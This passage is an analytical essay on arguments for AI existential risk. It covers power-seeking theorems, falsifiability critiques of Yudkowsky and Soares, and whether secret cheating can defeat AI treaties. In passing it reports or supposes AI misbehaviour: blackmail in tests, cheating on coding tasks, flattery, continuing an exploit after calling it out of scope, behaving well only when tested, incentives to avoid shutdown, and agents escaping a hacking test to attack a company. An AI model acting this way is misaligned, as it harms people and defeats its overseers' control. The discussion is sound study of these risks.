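Turner had already corrected his reading of an early draft in a 2019 post, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*. For example, a student could go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third. Being at trade school gives the student more power, because college is still possible afterwards and all three careers remain open. But if each career is equally likely to be the favourite, the student goes straight to college two times in three. Turner concluded that agents don't always head for the most powerful states, some of which are "just too out-of-the-way".

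In their 2022 paper, Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimal choice with a weaker condition, retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable if, whenever it picks from a smaller set of outcomes, some swap of its settings would make it pick from a larger set instead. If n different swaps would do this, at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller one. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2. A program that runs into the ghost whatever its settings isn't retargetable, so the result doesn't apply to it.

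This covers many more systems, but developers wouldn't choose most of the settings. Turner and Tadepalli also note that training with rewards doesn't necessarily produce a system that pursues reward. The rewards adjust the network during training, but they don't settle what it then does in new situations. So swapping two rewards on paper might not swap what the trained system does. They speculate that more capable training methods will be more retargetable.

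### From useful to catastrophic

David Thorstad, the philosopher who doubts that existential risk will fall to almost nothing, thinks the argument has a bigger problem. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

1. Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
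2. Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. So the first claim doesn't imply the second. The third claim is much stronger than the second, since most people want some money but very few want to rule the world. Only the third supports the conclusion that power-seeking AI threatens humanity's survival.

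Thorstad accepts that training can give systems goals that differ from what people intended. In one simulated garden, a program rewarded for having few visibly dry tomato plants put a bucket over its head. But he doubts that a highly intelligent system would misunderstand its instructions so crudely. He asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a system will act, though. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, an agent called an exploit out of scope and then argued for continuing with it. There is a separate dispute about whether the argument has to predict how current systems behave.

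He makes three objections to the theorem. The first is that it doesn't show that any AI system will try to disempower humanity, though resistance to shutdown would matter if one did. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, and an agent could seek it in order to save the whales. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the theorem as a proof of catastrophe, but a regulator who needs to be able to switch systems off would still care about shutdown avoidance in a system with modest goals.

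Thorstad's second objection replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent harmlessly counts sheep, and can move around but never leave. If Dreamland has 98 states, there are only two end states outside it, and all the rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, then the best state is in Dreamland 98% of the time. So either we can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would regard the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case the number of states doesn't matter.

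Almost everyone would choose the second answer. Defenders can then say that agents would care about the differences between states outside Dreamland but not about the differences between states inside it. That is plausible, but it is an assumption about what agents value, and the theorem was supposed to hold without such an assumption.

The third objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. Suppose a man can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these options at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign the four numbers to the four options, and 18 of them make a crime the best option. It doesn't follow that he had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal, because his upbringing didn't shape his values at random. Thorstad argues that a superintelligent system with decent training data is no more likely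 than this man to end up with values permuted in this way.

The objection shows that we can't infer how likely bad values are from permutations alone, but it doesn't show that training will produce good ones. Thorstad relies on the system's capacity for moral learning, and a system could learn what people consider right without wanting to do it, as the orthogonality thesis implies. We would need to know how training affects a system's goals to settle the matter.

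Thorstad also concludes that we can't show that AI agents will be dangerously power-seeking without substantive assumptions about how they are built, how they learn and what environments they train in. He adds that writers should say which kind of power they mean. He points to Britain's 2023 summit on AI risk, more than $600 million given to the Future of Life Institute in 2024 for work on such risks, and SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's legislature passed. He argues that this much concern needs a correspondingly strong argument, and that the argument from power-seeking isn't strong enough yet. His criticism doesn't apply to the race models or *Gradual Disempowerment*, which need no premise about what most possible agents want.

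### What would an agent with random goals do?

Gallow grants the premise that Thorstad rejects, that we know nothing about a superintelligent agent's desires, and asks what we could still predict. He defines this ignorance by three conditions: we expect the agent to like every possible world equally, our uncertainty is symmetric around that expectation, and learning how much it likes some worlds gives us no information about how much it likes others. The agent can care about its own actions as well as their results, so one that loves calculating pi may not want to stop in order to conquer the world.

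Under these conditions, each of any two actions is equally likely to be the better one. With three or more actions, Gallow finds some biases. If we also assume that the agent's desires follow a normal distribution, it is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. This effect can be small. For example, if one action has a guaranteed outcome and two others each have two equally likely outcomes, with all five outcomes different, the guaranteed action is best about 36.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% without the bias. In many decisions, the agent is also more likely to keep its desires than to change them, as Bostrom predicted.

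The last bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose the agent is offered one prize a day for five days, can take only one, and must take the last if it has refused the others. It has an 80% chance of refusing the first prize. This bias can work against survival. Suppose the agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. It is more likely to play roulette, because that offers more later choices. Gallow found no general bias towards acquiring resources or technology, and concluded that his results support Bostrom's fears only weakly.

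Readers of Gallow's posted draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, objected to the model. One pointed out that two complete plans can be equally likely to beat each other even though almost all the best plans start the same way. In the prizes example, taking the first prize is as likely to beat taking the second as to lose to it, yet the agent will probably start by waiting. So a result about pairs of plans is little evidence of whether agents will start by acquiring technology.

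The same reader described a world in which better technology makes each later action ten times as powerful. Suppose an agent has 100 steps, and each can move some quantity up or down by 0.01, so it can move the quantity by at most 1 in total. If it spends the first step on technology, each of the other 99 can move the quantity by 0.1, for a total of up to 9.9. The agent should therefore start with technology whether it wants the quantity as high or as low as possible.

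Gallow's conditions hide this advantage because they treat how much an agent likes one value of the quantity as independent of how much it likes the next. Under that assumption, being able to push further in one direction has no special appeal. Other readers objected to the assumption, since we'd expect an agent to value similar worlds similarly. Their objection is convincing, because most goals anyone has described, from making paperclips to curing cancer, give similar worlds similar value.

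Gallow replied that an agent is more likely to choose a power-seeking plan because there are many of them, but less likely to because they are unpredictable. He had no idea which effect would be larger in the reader's example. He had tried to choose the most natural way to spread probability over desires, and he asked his critics to propose a better one. One reader answered that the only non-arbitrary distribution is the one that actual training produces, so we have to study how training creates goals to find out how likely dangerous ones are. Gallow gives much the same advice at the end of his paper.

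### How much of the thesis survives?

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes the best case that some of it does. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that no outcome is more likely than another to be its favourite. He also rules out the case where it likes all outcomes equally, but doesn't require its desires for different outcomes to be independent. On his account, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes).

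How strongly agents converge on power depends on what "wider" means. If one choice keeps every lottery that another offers and adds some, a random agent is more likely to take it. If it extends the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to take it, even at a small risk. Money might come close to extending the range this way, because it helps with many different ends. But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and then neither result applies.

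Tarsney proves that no ranking of situations by power can predict the more likely choice in every case. With four possible outcomes, his proof works like this. Option A lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the other three at 1/6 each. The expected utilities are:

| Agent | Option A | Option B |
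|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent prefers A and the hard-to-please agent prefers B. So to tell which option a random agent will probably take, we need to know which sort is more common, and we can't infer that from our ignorance about which outcomes an agent likes.

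The thesis is more predictive when an agent could get near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent would find that attractive unless it was already doing well or trying would require a large sacrifice. Tarsney expects the thesis to be relatively uninformative in a world with many competing powers, where no agent can hope for that much power. He also concedes that an agent might dislike seeking power, and that he has given no reason to think real systems will have random goals. But he points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power should worry us.

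Another defence avoids probability measures, so Gallow's doubts about how to measure possible goals don't apply to it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that if a goal requires a system to keep operating until some date, shutting the system down earlier makes success less likely, whatever the goal is. But *The Veto Variable* concedes that this establishes an incentive to avoid shutdown but doesn't predict behaviour, because it doesn't show how strong the incentive is. Gallow gives the example of an agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has a reason to avoid being switched off on the way to the shop, but not to hoard resources, which would delay the milk.

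### "Most possible futures leave people without control"

Arguments about governance can take the same form. Suppose a planner lists ten possible futures for a world with advanced AI and finds that people lose control in nine of them. The chance of losing control is 90% only if all ten are equally likely. If she splits the tenth future into nine versions with different voting systems and treats all eighteen futures as equally likely, the chance falls to 50%.

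People also work towards some futures and against others, so the possible futures aren't equally likely. Most ways of arranging a thousand bricks don't make a wall, so bricks that fall off a lorry are unlikely to form one, but that is little reason to doubt that a bricklayer can build one. If people's efforts make the one good future 36 times as likely as each of the nine bad ones, they keep control with a probability of 80%. The planner has to argue for how large that ratio is, because she can't work it out from her list. Kulveit and colleagues do better in this respect, since they describe how competition could push people out of their roles even if nobody wanted that.

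"Without control" is as ambiguous as "power". It could mean that people have less influence than today, that they can't reverse some decisions, or that they can never regain control, and a list that mixes these will exaggerate the worst one. More power for AI systems also needn't mean less for people. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want the same toppings and would each give way to anyone who asked for something else, so each has absolute power over the pizza. People and AI systems would compete for power if they wanted different things and wouldn't give way, and the argument also has to show that this will happen.

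Counting matters more when nobody can tell the good cases from the bad. Suppose ten goals fit a system's training equally well, nine of them are dangerous, and training favours none of them. Then the chance of a dangerous goal is 90%. If safe systems always pass a test that catches 80% of dangerous ones, a system that passes has about a 64% chance of being dangerous. If the test catches 99%, the chance is about 8%. But if a dangerous system can recognise the test and behave well during it, the chance could rise most of the way back to 90%.

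## Is an argument worthless if it makes no early predictions?

An argument that makes no early predictions isn't worthless, because it can still be correct and people can still check its premises. But nobody can become more confident in its conclusion by watching early events, so anyone who claims to be nearly certain of it needs some other reason to be. The question comes up mostly about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, because on the most pessimistic view nobody would survive the event that showed whether the argument was right.

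### What Popper asked for

In 1934 the philosopher Karl Popper proposed that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that it rules out some possible observation. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because it rules out a black swan, but "somewhere there is a swan that isn't white" is not, because however many white swans people find, there could be one of another color elsewhere. Popper admired Einstein's theory of gravity because observation could have refuted it. The theory implied that starlight grazing the sun bends by about 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian value, and the astronomers who measured the bending during the eclipse of 1919 could have found a different amount. He contrasted this with Alfred Adler's psychology, which could use feelings of inferiority to explain both a man who drowns a child and a man who dies trying to save one.

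Popper wanted to separate science from other kinds of thinking, but he didn't claim that everything outside science is worthless. One of his examples was atomism, the idea that matter consists of atoms. Nobody could test it for two thousand years, but it guided the people who eventually made it testable.

The physicist Pierre Duhem had already described a difficulty for any such rule in 1906. A theory T rarely predicts anything by itself. It needs further assumptions A, about the instruments for example, and if the predicted observation O doesn't occur, logic doesn't tell us which part to blame:

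(T and A) → O
not O
therefore: not T, or not A

In the 1840s, Uranus wasn't following the orbit calculated from Newton's theory. Astronomers kept the theory and dropped the assumption that they knew all the planets, and in 1846 they found Neptune within a degree of its predicted position. When Mercury's orbit also differed from the calculations, they predicted another unknown planet, Vulcan. Vulcan doesn't exist, and the discrepancy came from an error in Newton's theory.

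Another philosopher, Imre Lakatos, drew a rule from such cases in 1970. He applied it to whole research programmes, in which scientists protect a core of assumptions by changing the others. A programme is progressive if the changes lead to new predictions and some of these come true. It is degenerating if the changes only explain facts that were already known. Lakatos thought it could be rational to stay with a degenerating programme, because it may recover, provided its supporters admit how badly it is doing. Paul Feyerabend objected that, without a deadline for recovery, the rule never forbids scientists from staying with a programme.

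### The charge against Yudkowsky and Soares

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that an AI trained by anything like today's methods will develop preferences that its developers neither intended nor foresaw. They expect that once the AI is powerful enough, it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. They compare training to evolution. It would have been hard to predict that natural selection would produce a species that enjoys ice cream, and they think it is just as hard to predict what a trained AI will want.

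Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, replied that the book offers parables instead of evidence. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, whom MIRI pays to warn people about AI, the three have a stake in the answer, because they run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all valuable work in the economy. They want the prediction to follow from a theory that has passed tests on existing systems, though they agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts only what future superintelligent systems will do.

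The word "functionally" is necessary because the book's title is falsifiable in Popper's sense. It would be proven false if somebody built a superintelligence and everyone survived. The complaint is that no observation can count against the claim before a superintelligence is built, when people still have to decide whether to build one.

Barnett and colleagues weaken the complaint that the theory is untestable by making a second one. They say that the theory would most naturally lead us to expect AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that we rarely if ever catch one doing so in millions of daily conversations. If that is right, the theory can be tested, because it makes an early prediction that has failed.

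The disagreement is over the kind of assumption Duhem's point brings out. "AI systems have alien preferences" leads to "we will catch them plotting" only if a system with hostile aims would act on them now. A commentator who writes as S.K. rejects that assumption in a line-by-line reply to the essay, arguing that no current model could take over or survive without people, so a model that wanted to take over would gain nothing by trying. The reply is reasonable and not ad hoc, since power is worth seeking only when an agent has some chance of getting it. But if the theory leads us to expect good behaviour from weak systems, their good behaviour can't refute it, and their minor bad behaviour does little to confirm it.

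In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence, including a model that blackmailed people in a test, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, a chatbot that began to flatter its users, and one that called itself "MechaHitler". They say these cases look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that a theory of "human drives" fits them better, because people also cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. S.K. counters that a version of ChatGPT developed an obsession with spirals, which few humans share.

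Neither label is very useful here, because a system trained on billions of pages of human writing will almost always do things that some human has done, but rarely in quite the way a human would. One reader of Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the label may not matter, since a single superintelligent human with selfish aims would also be dangerous.

Their remaining criticism is closer to Lakatos than to Popper. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models, or that such capable systems would be so easy to make friendly, and that they have always explained afterwards why their theory allowed it. Lakatos would call this a degenerating research programme, and the charge has some force. Some defenders credit MIRI with predicting that AI systems would exploit loopholes in the way developers reward them. But another reader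 of the essay traced such failures back to a 1998 paper, published before MIRI existed, in which researchers trained a simulated cyclist. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal and forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius. Even a correct prediction counts little in a programme's favour if the field already took it for granted.

### Unfalsifiable compared with what?

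Barnett had made much the same complaint in a discussion of MIRI's (2024) post on its communications strategy. An opponent replied that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. Suppose a dog sits in a burning room. One observer says the fire will grow and kill the dog, a second says it will go out, and a third says it will grow but somehow spare the dog. If the fire grows, that refutes the second observer but doesn't help us choose between the first and the third. Their theories are equally untested against each other, so "your theory is unfalsifiable, therefore mine is true" is a bad argument, because either of them could use it.

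The opponent added that those who feared AI had already won one argument, against the many people who used to say that human-level AI wouldn't come in their lifetimes. Some of those people now accept that it is coming, but say that it will be harmless and call the opposite view unfalsifiable.

The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2017) had encountered this pattern at a seminar in Gothenburg. He compares the hypothesis that superintelligence is too hard for people to build by 2100 with the hypothesis that they could build it by then if nothing stops them. Two colleagues treated the first like "all swans are white", to be believed until somebody produced a counterexample, and dismissed every argument for the second as a "mere logical possibility". Haggstrom imagines an opponent who, just as self-servingly, puts the burden of proof on the other side. This person says that if superintelligence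 is out of reach, there must be some provable obstacle, and that we should assume there is none until someone exhibits it.

One colleague compared the worry about AI to the fear that CERN's particle collider would create a black hole and destroy the world. Haggstrom answered that physicists had published strong arguments that this risk was tiny, and that nobody had done the same for AI. His answer seems right, because a low probability estimate needs reasons just as a high one does.

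But another participant in the discussion with Barnett pointed out that falsifiability isn't always symmetric. Looking at the sky can refute the theory that it is green or the theory that it isn't, but not the theory that it could be either. Similarly, "no prophet will ever return" would be refuted if one appeared tomorrow, but no number of days without a prophet can refute "a prophet will return some day". In this ordinary, Popperian sense, Barnett could fairly call one side's theory unfalsifiable without saying anything about his own.

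The two sides are talking about different things: whether two theories make the same predictions, which is a symmetric relation between them, and how much a single theory rules out. A claim such as "an AI could be charismatic" rules out very little, since even a thousand dull chatbots would not refute it. Early writing about superintelligence contains many such claims.

### What the evidence can move

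Probabilities make it possible to respect both points. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, can be written in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the theory is true ÷ its probability if the rival is true)

Suppose we give a theory a 10% chance and its only rival 90%, so the odds are 1 to 9. Evidence that is three times as likely under the theory as under its rival changes the odds to 3 to 9, which raises the theory's chance to 25%. Evidence that is equally likely under both leaves the chance at 10%, however dramatic the evidence is.

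The formula also penalises vague theories. If one theory predicts a blue sky with certainty and another gives blue and green equal probability, a blue sky doubles the odds in favour of the first because its prediction was more specific, though the second hasn't been refuted. The prophet's followers' theory loses support in the same way unless they refuse to name a rate for his return. If it gives him a 10% chance of returning each year, the chance that he would stay away for twenty years was 12%, and someone who began 50% confident in the theory should now be about 11% confident.

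If an observation would raise our confidence in a theory, failing to find it when we look must lower that confidence. Suppose the evidence that raised our confidence from 10% to 25% had a 60% probability under the theory and 20% under the rival. If we had looked for that evidence and not found it, our confidence should have dropped to about 5%. So if blackmail and cheating by AI systems support the theory of alien drives, a year without such cases would have counted against it. Anyone who has grown more pessimistic because of recent events has therefore been treating the theory as testable, even if they say it isn't.

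The post *the unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence* complains that when critics rule out one route to catastrophe, believers find another. Having many routes isn't a fault in itself. If ten independent routes each carry a 2% risk, the total risk is about 18.3%, and ruling one out lowers it to 16.6%. Believers can therefore reasonably keep their conclusion after losing one route, but they should lower their estimate of the risk.

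Yudkowsky and Soares say the friendliness of today's chatbots should change our views very little, because developers repeatedly trained them to sound friendly and they would sound that way whatever they wanted. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could equally suspect a coworker who brings cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone. We dismiss that suspicion because we have long experience of coworkers and very few are poisoners, so we start from a low probability. We have no comparable experience of superintelligent machines.

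Still, friendly behaviour should count as some evidence that training instilled the intended values. Suppose a conversation has a 99% chance of being friendly if it did and a 90% chance if it didn't. One friendly conversation would then lower a 50% suspicion that it didn't to about 48%, and fifty independent ones would lower it to below 1%. But fifty conversations with the same model are close to a single test of its training, so the suspicion should fall much less than that. Friendly behaviour in situations quite unlike the training would be stronger evidence, and Barnett and colleagues are right that people put these systems in new situations every day.

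The force of the "unfalsifiable" objection also depends on the prior probability of doom one starts with. In 2024, Barnett started with a low prior, based on the record of earlier technologies, and added that no successful prediction had raised it. His argument is respectable, but it rests mostly on that record. Someone who thinks that a machine smarter than people has little in common with cars and electricity will start with a different prior, and observations that fit both views equally well won't bring the two sides closer to agreement.

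### Can the end be easier to predict than the path?

Yudkowsky answers the demand for early predictions by arguing that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the steps that lead to it. This is sometimes true. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute has a 50% chance of decaying in the next minute, but it will almost certainly decay within the hour. A beginner playing a top chess program can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves.

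In both examples, though, the confidence comes from earlier observations. Physicists know the half-life because they have watched large numbers of such atoms, and the same theory predicts that half of a large sample will have decayed after a minute. The chess program has beaten many people before. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can usually tell us where to point a telescope tonight. Leonardo da Vinci had no working aircraft to study, but he inferred from birds only that human flight was possible. MIRI's critics mostly accept that a dangerous superintelligence is possible, but they object to the confidence that it would kill everyone, and the examples give little support for that confidence.

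Whether early evidence could exist depends on how AI develops. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that engineers will have only one try, because they can test their methods only on AIs too weak to kill us, and the methods must then work on one strong enough to succeed. If behaviour changes once an AI is that strong, tests on weak systems are poor evidence about strong ones. Barnett and colleagues expect no such sudden change. They place Microsoft between a harmless tool and a conqueror, since nobody can simply switch it off but it can't take over the world. They argue that AI systems will pass through the same middle range, and that developers will be able to find and fix problems on the way. S.K. replies with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company improves its systems step by step. The early systems are aligned, but a later one isn't, and nobody notices until its successor turns against people.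 A scenario shows only that this could happen, but that is enough to refute the claim that gradual progress guarantees an early warning.

Researchers can study other premises now. Barnett and colleagues argue that evolution is a poor guide to AI because it shapes only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns in its lifetime, while training adjusts every parameter of a network directly. A reader objected that developers' control is less precise than this suggests, because they adjust those parameters through a measure of error and a rule that are both simple enough to fit easily into a genome. Experiments on existing systems can test how closely a network's behaviour follows what developers rewarded, even if they can't test how a superintelligence would behave.

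### Would an attack by AI agents settle anything?

Suppose hundreds of AI agents break out of a hacking test and attack an outside company to find out how the test's scorer works. Both camps could claim the attack as evidence.

A supporter of Yudkowsky and Soares could point out that the agents pursued something their developers never intended, and harmed a stranger in the process. Yudkowsky and Soares already claim in their appendix that AI systems steer in directions that "only mostly coincide with helpfulness". But Barnett and colleagues wrote that the most plausible risks are those with precedents, and named reward hacking, where a system exploits the way developers score it. They also predicted a period in which AI systems could resist control in some circumstances and not in others. An attack aimed at a scorer would fit their account well.

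So the attack would hardly separate these two theories. It would do much more damage to another, which Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to the AI companies, that making AI systems nice is easy. The following probabilities are invented, but they show how this works:

| Theory | Chance before | Probability of such an incident | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making AI nice is easy | 30% | 5% | 6% |
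| Problems arise, and developers can fix them in time | 60% | 30% | 77% |
| Problems arise, and end in catastrophe | 10% | 40% | 17% |

The catastrophic theory gains 7 points, mostly because the easy theory becomes much less likely. The catastrophic theory's odds against the middle theory improve only from 1 in 6 to 1 in 4.5, so someone who had never believed the easy theory would learn little about whether humanity is doomed.

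An attack by hundreds of agents wouldn't necessarily refute Barnett and colleagues' claim that harmful behaviour is rare. If the agents were copies of one model and could read each other's messages, the attack would be closer to one bad decision than to hundreds. If they attacked to work out how they were being graded, that wouldn't settle whether AI drives are alien or human either, because people under pressure also try to work out how an examiner marks.

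How long the developer took to notice might matter more, because the optimistic theory depends on developers catching problems in time. People could survive a delay of a few days with today's systems. The two theories differ on whether people could survive such a delay with far more capable systems, and we can't learn this from an incident with today's systems.

### Evidence from the lack of alternatives

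Physicists have had a similar dispute over string theory, which describes matter at energies far beyond the reach of any particle collider. Richard Dawid, a physicist turned philosopher, argued in *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013) that a theory can gain support even when its own predictions haven't been tested. He calls this non-empirical confirmation and describes three forms. Scientists may have searched hard for an alternative and found none. The theory may turn out to explain things it wasn't designed to explain. Earlier theories in the same field that scientists trusted for similar reasons may have later passed their tests.

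The first form, the no-alternatives argument, is the most important. Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger proved a version of it in 2015. Their proof assumes that we don't know how many alternatives to a theory exist, and that the fewer there are, the more likely the theory is to be right and the more likely scientists are to find none. A failed search is then evidence that there are few alternatives, and therefore evidence for the theory.

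For example, suppose a theory has either one undiscovered rival or nine, with equal probability, and that the theory and its rivals are all equally likely to be true. The theory's chance of being true is then 1/2 in the first case and 1/10 in the second, or 30% overall. Researchers look for rivals, with a 20% chance of finding each one, and find none. The probability of finding none is 80% if there is one rival and about 13% if there are nine, so there is probably only one, and the theory's chance of being true rises to about 44%.

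But if the problem is so hard that each rival had only a 1% chance of being found, the same failure to find one raises the theory's probability from 30% to only 31%. To know which case we are in, we have to know how good the field is at finding theories, but the field can't count the ones it has missed. The philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued that scientists regularly fail to think of alternatives that their successors find convincing. In 1850 no physicist had a serious rival to Newton's theory of gravity, which was replaced 65 years later.

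Dawid answers that the three forms have to work together. We can use a field's record to judge how far to trust its failed searches for alternatives. Particle physicists believed in the Higgs boson for decades, largely because they had no good alternative, and found it in 2012. But the record is mixed. Many of the same physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider to find the particles predicted by supersymmetry, which they considered the best solution to a puzzle about the Higgs boson's mass, and those particles haven't appeared. The name "non-empirical" is also slightly misleading, since a failed search for alternatives and a track record are both observations, though of physicists instead of particles.

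People in the AI debate use no-alternatives arguments without calling them that. S.K. argues that there is no known goal we could safely give a superintelligence and no known way to align one, and treats this as a reason to expect disaster. Haggstrom's imaginary optimist uses the same reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion, that there is no obstacle because none is known. The strength of either argument depends on how thorough the search has been. A small number of people have looked for ways to align a superintelligence for about 25 years, and for most of that time they had no capable systems to study, so their failure so far should make us only slightly more pessimistic. The field also has no earlier successes of the kind that Dawid's argument relies on. A no-alternatives argument can't support the theory of alien drives in particular, because Barnett and colleagues have already proposed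 an alternative.

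## How can a structural argument be tested by reasoning alone?

Reasoning alone can show that an argument fails and which premises need evidence, but it can't show that a premise about the world is true. Six tests cover most of what it can do: write out every premise, check that the conclusion follows, look for a case where the premises hold and the conclusion doesn't, see whether the same reasoning would lead to a false conclusion elsewhere, add up the doubt about the premises, and state in advance what would refute the premises.

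All six apply to the common argument that no agreement to limit AI can last, because each party gains by cheating in secret. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses a version in which states are too tempted to gain an advantage in the AI race by defecting. MIRI, which has proposed a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, calls cheating through covert projects a common objection.

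### Writing out the premises

As it stands, the argument has one premise, that each party gains by cheating in secret. It leaves out why a party would act on that gain, and why cheating would end the agreement. A fuller version is:

1. At least one party would benefit from cheating if nobody caught it.
2. No system of inspections and penalties makes the expected cost of cheating greater than the benefit.
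3. A party cheats whenever it expects to benefit overall.
4. Once a party cheats, the agreement stops limiting AI, and nobody can restore it.

Therefore no agreement keeps limiting AI.

Writing this out shows that the word "last" is ambiguous. Secret cheating gives the other parties no reason to leave, so the treaty remains in force on paper. If they leave because they found out, the cheating wasn't secret. The argument works better if "last" means "keep limiting AI", so the fuller version uses that meaning.

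Unstated premises are common in this debate. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, on which researchers and executives talk at length. They collected 1,943 conclusions, 76% of which rested on at least one unstated premise. Speakers stated about 91% of their claims about present facts, but left out about a third of their causal claims and roughly 40% of their definitions and value judgements. The cheating argument fits this pattern because it lacked two causal claims and a definition. The 76% figure is approximate because the language models filled the gaps on the assumption that each speaker meant to be coherent. A less generous reader might have judged some of these arguments invalid instead of supplying a hidden premise.

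### Does the conclusion follow?

A computer can check the fuller version. Let G stand for "a party would benefit if nobody caught it", N for "inspections and penalties don't deter cheating", C for "a party cheats" and L for "the agreement keeps limiting AI". The argument becomes:

G
N
(G and N) → C
C → not L
therefore: not L

Each of the four statements is either true or false, which gives 16 combinations. None of them makes every premise true and the conclusion false, so the argument is valid. If we delete N, exactly one combination makes the remaining premises true and the conclusion false. In that combination, cheating would be advantageous if nobody caught it, but inspections deter it, nobody cheats, and the agreement keeps working. The original argument therefore depended on an unstated premise about inspections.

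This method works for much longer arguments. Thirty statements have about a billion combinations of true and false, which a computer can check quickly. Arguments about "every state" or "some agreement" often need a richer logic. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no algorithm can decide whether every argument in that logic is valid. Programs called proof assistants can still check a proof that somebody has written.

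But a program can't check whether a word keeps its meaning, and C has to refer to the same kind of cheating throughout. If "cheating" means any breach, it includes training one AI model slightly above the limit. Many governments would be tempted to do that, but it wouldn't end the agreement. If "cheating" means only a huge secret project to build superintelligence, it might end the agreement, but fewer governments would take the risk, so it is more doubtful that anyone will cheat.

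An argument's conclusion can also be slightly stronger than its premises support. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) writes out three arguments that critics of AI doom make in the press. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on such risks.) In one, a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints, such as gaining access to weapons of mass destruction, and people could intervene at each. The paper's version has the premise that people can "prevent or mitigate" the risk at a checkpoint, but it concludes that they can prevent it. If people could only ever mitigate the risk, the premise would be true and the conclusion false.

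### Looking for a countermodel

A countermodel is a consistent case in which an argument's premises are true and its conclusion is false. One countermodel is enough to show that the argument is invalid. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, gives an example from tennis. Mary can beat John, and John can beat Sue, in a tournament where Sue beats Mary, so the first two results don't imply that Mary beats Sue. The same pattern of inference is valid for test marks, because if Mary's mark is higher than John's and John's is higher than Sue's, then Mary's must be higher than Sue's.

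For the original cheating argument, a countermodel needs only two numbers. Suppose that cheating gains a state 10, that detection costs it 50, and that inspectors detect cheating with probability p. The state's expected gain is

10 − 50p

which is negative when p is above 20%. At 25%, cheating loses 2.5 on average. Every party would gain by cheating if it could be sure of secrecy, yet no party that reasons this way cheats, and the agreement lasts. If a state that gets caught also loses the 10, a detection probability above about 17% is enough.

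The benefit of cheating may also be smaller than it looks. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* models a state that can restart the race by defecting, which improves its chance of winning but brings back the risks the agreement had reduced. If defecting raises its chance of winning from 50% to 60% and the chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 25%, its chance of winning without a catastrophe falls from 47.5% to 45%. The state then does better to comply, even without inspectors.

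A countermodel doesn't show that real inspectors can reach a 20% chance of detection. A cheating state can also try to defeat the inspections, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers states that might spend billions of dollars doing so. In the numerical example, a state that spends 2 on concealment, cutting its chance of detection from 25% to 10%, can expect to gain 3.

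*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) presents a more detailed countermodel, in which inspectors have a limited time to catch a secret project before it puts the cheating state decisively ahead. If they catch it in time, the race resumes. In one worked case, a detection probability of about 32% makes cheating worth as much as complying, so any higher probability deters cheating. But near that threshold, a state that cheats anyway still succeeds about 68% of the time. Detection at this level deters only governments that do this calculation correctly.

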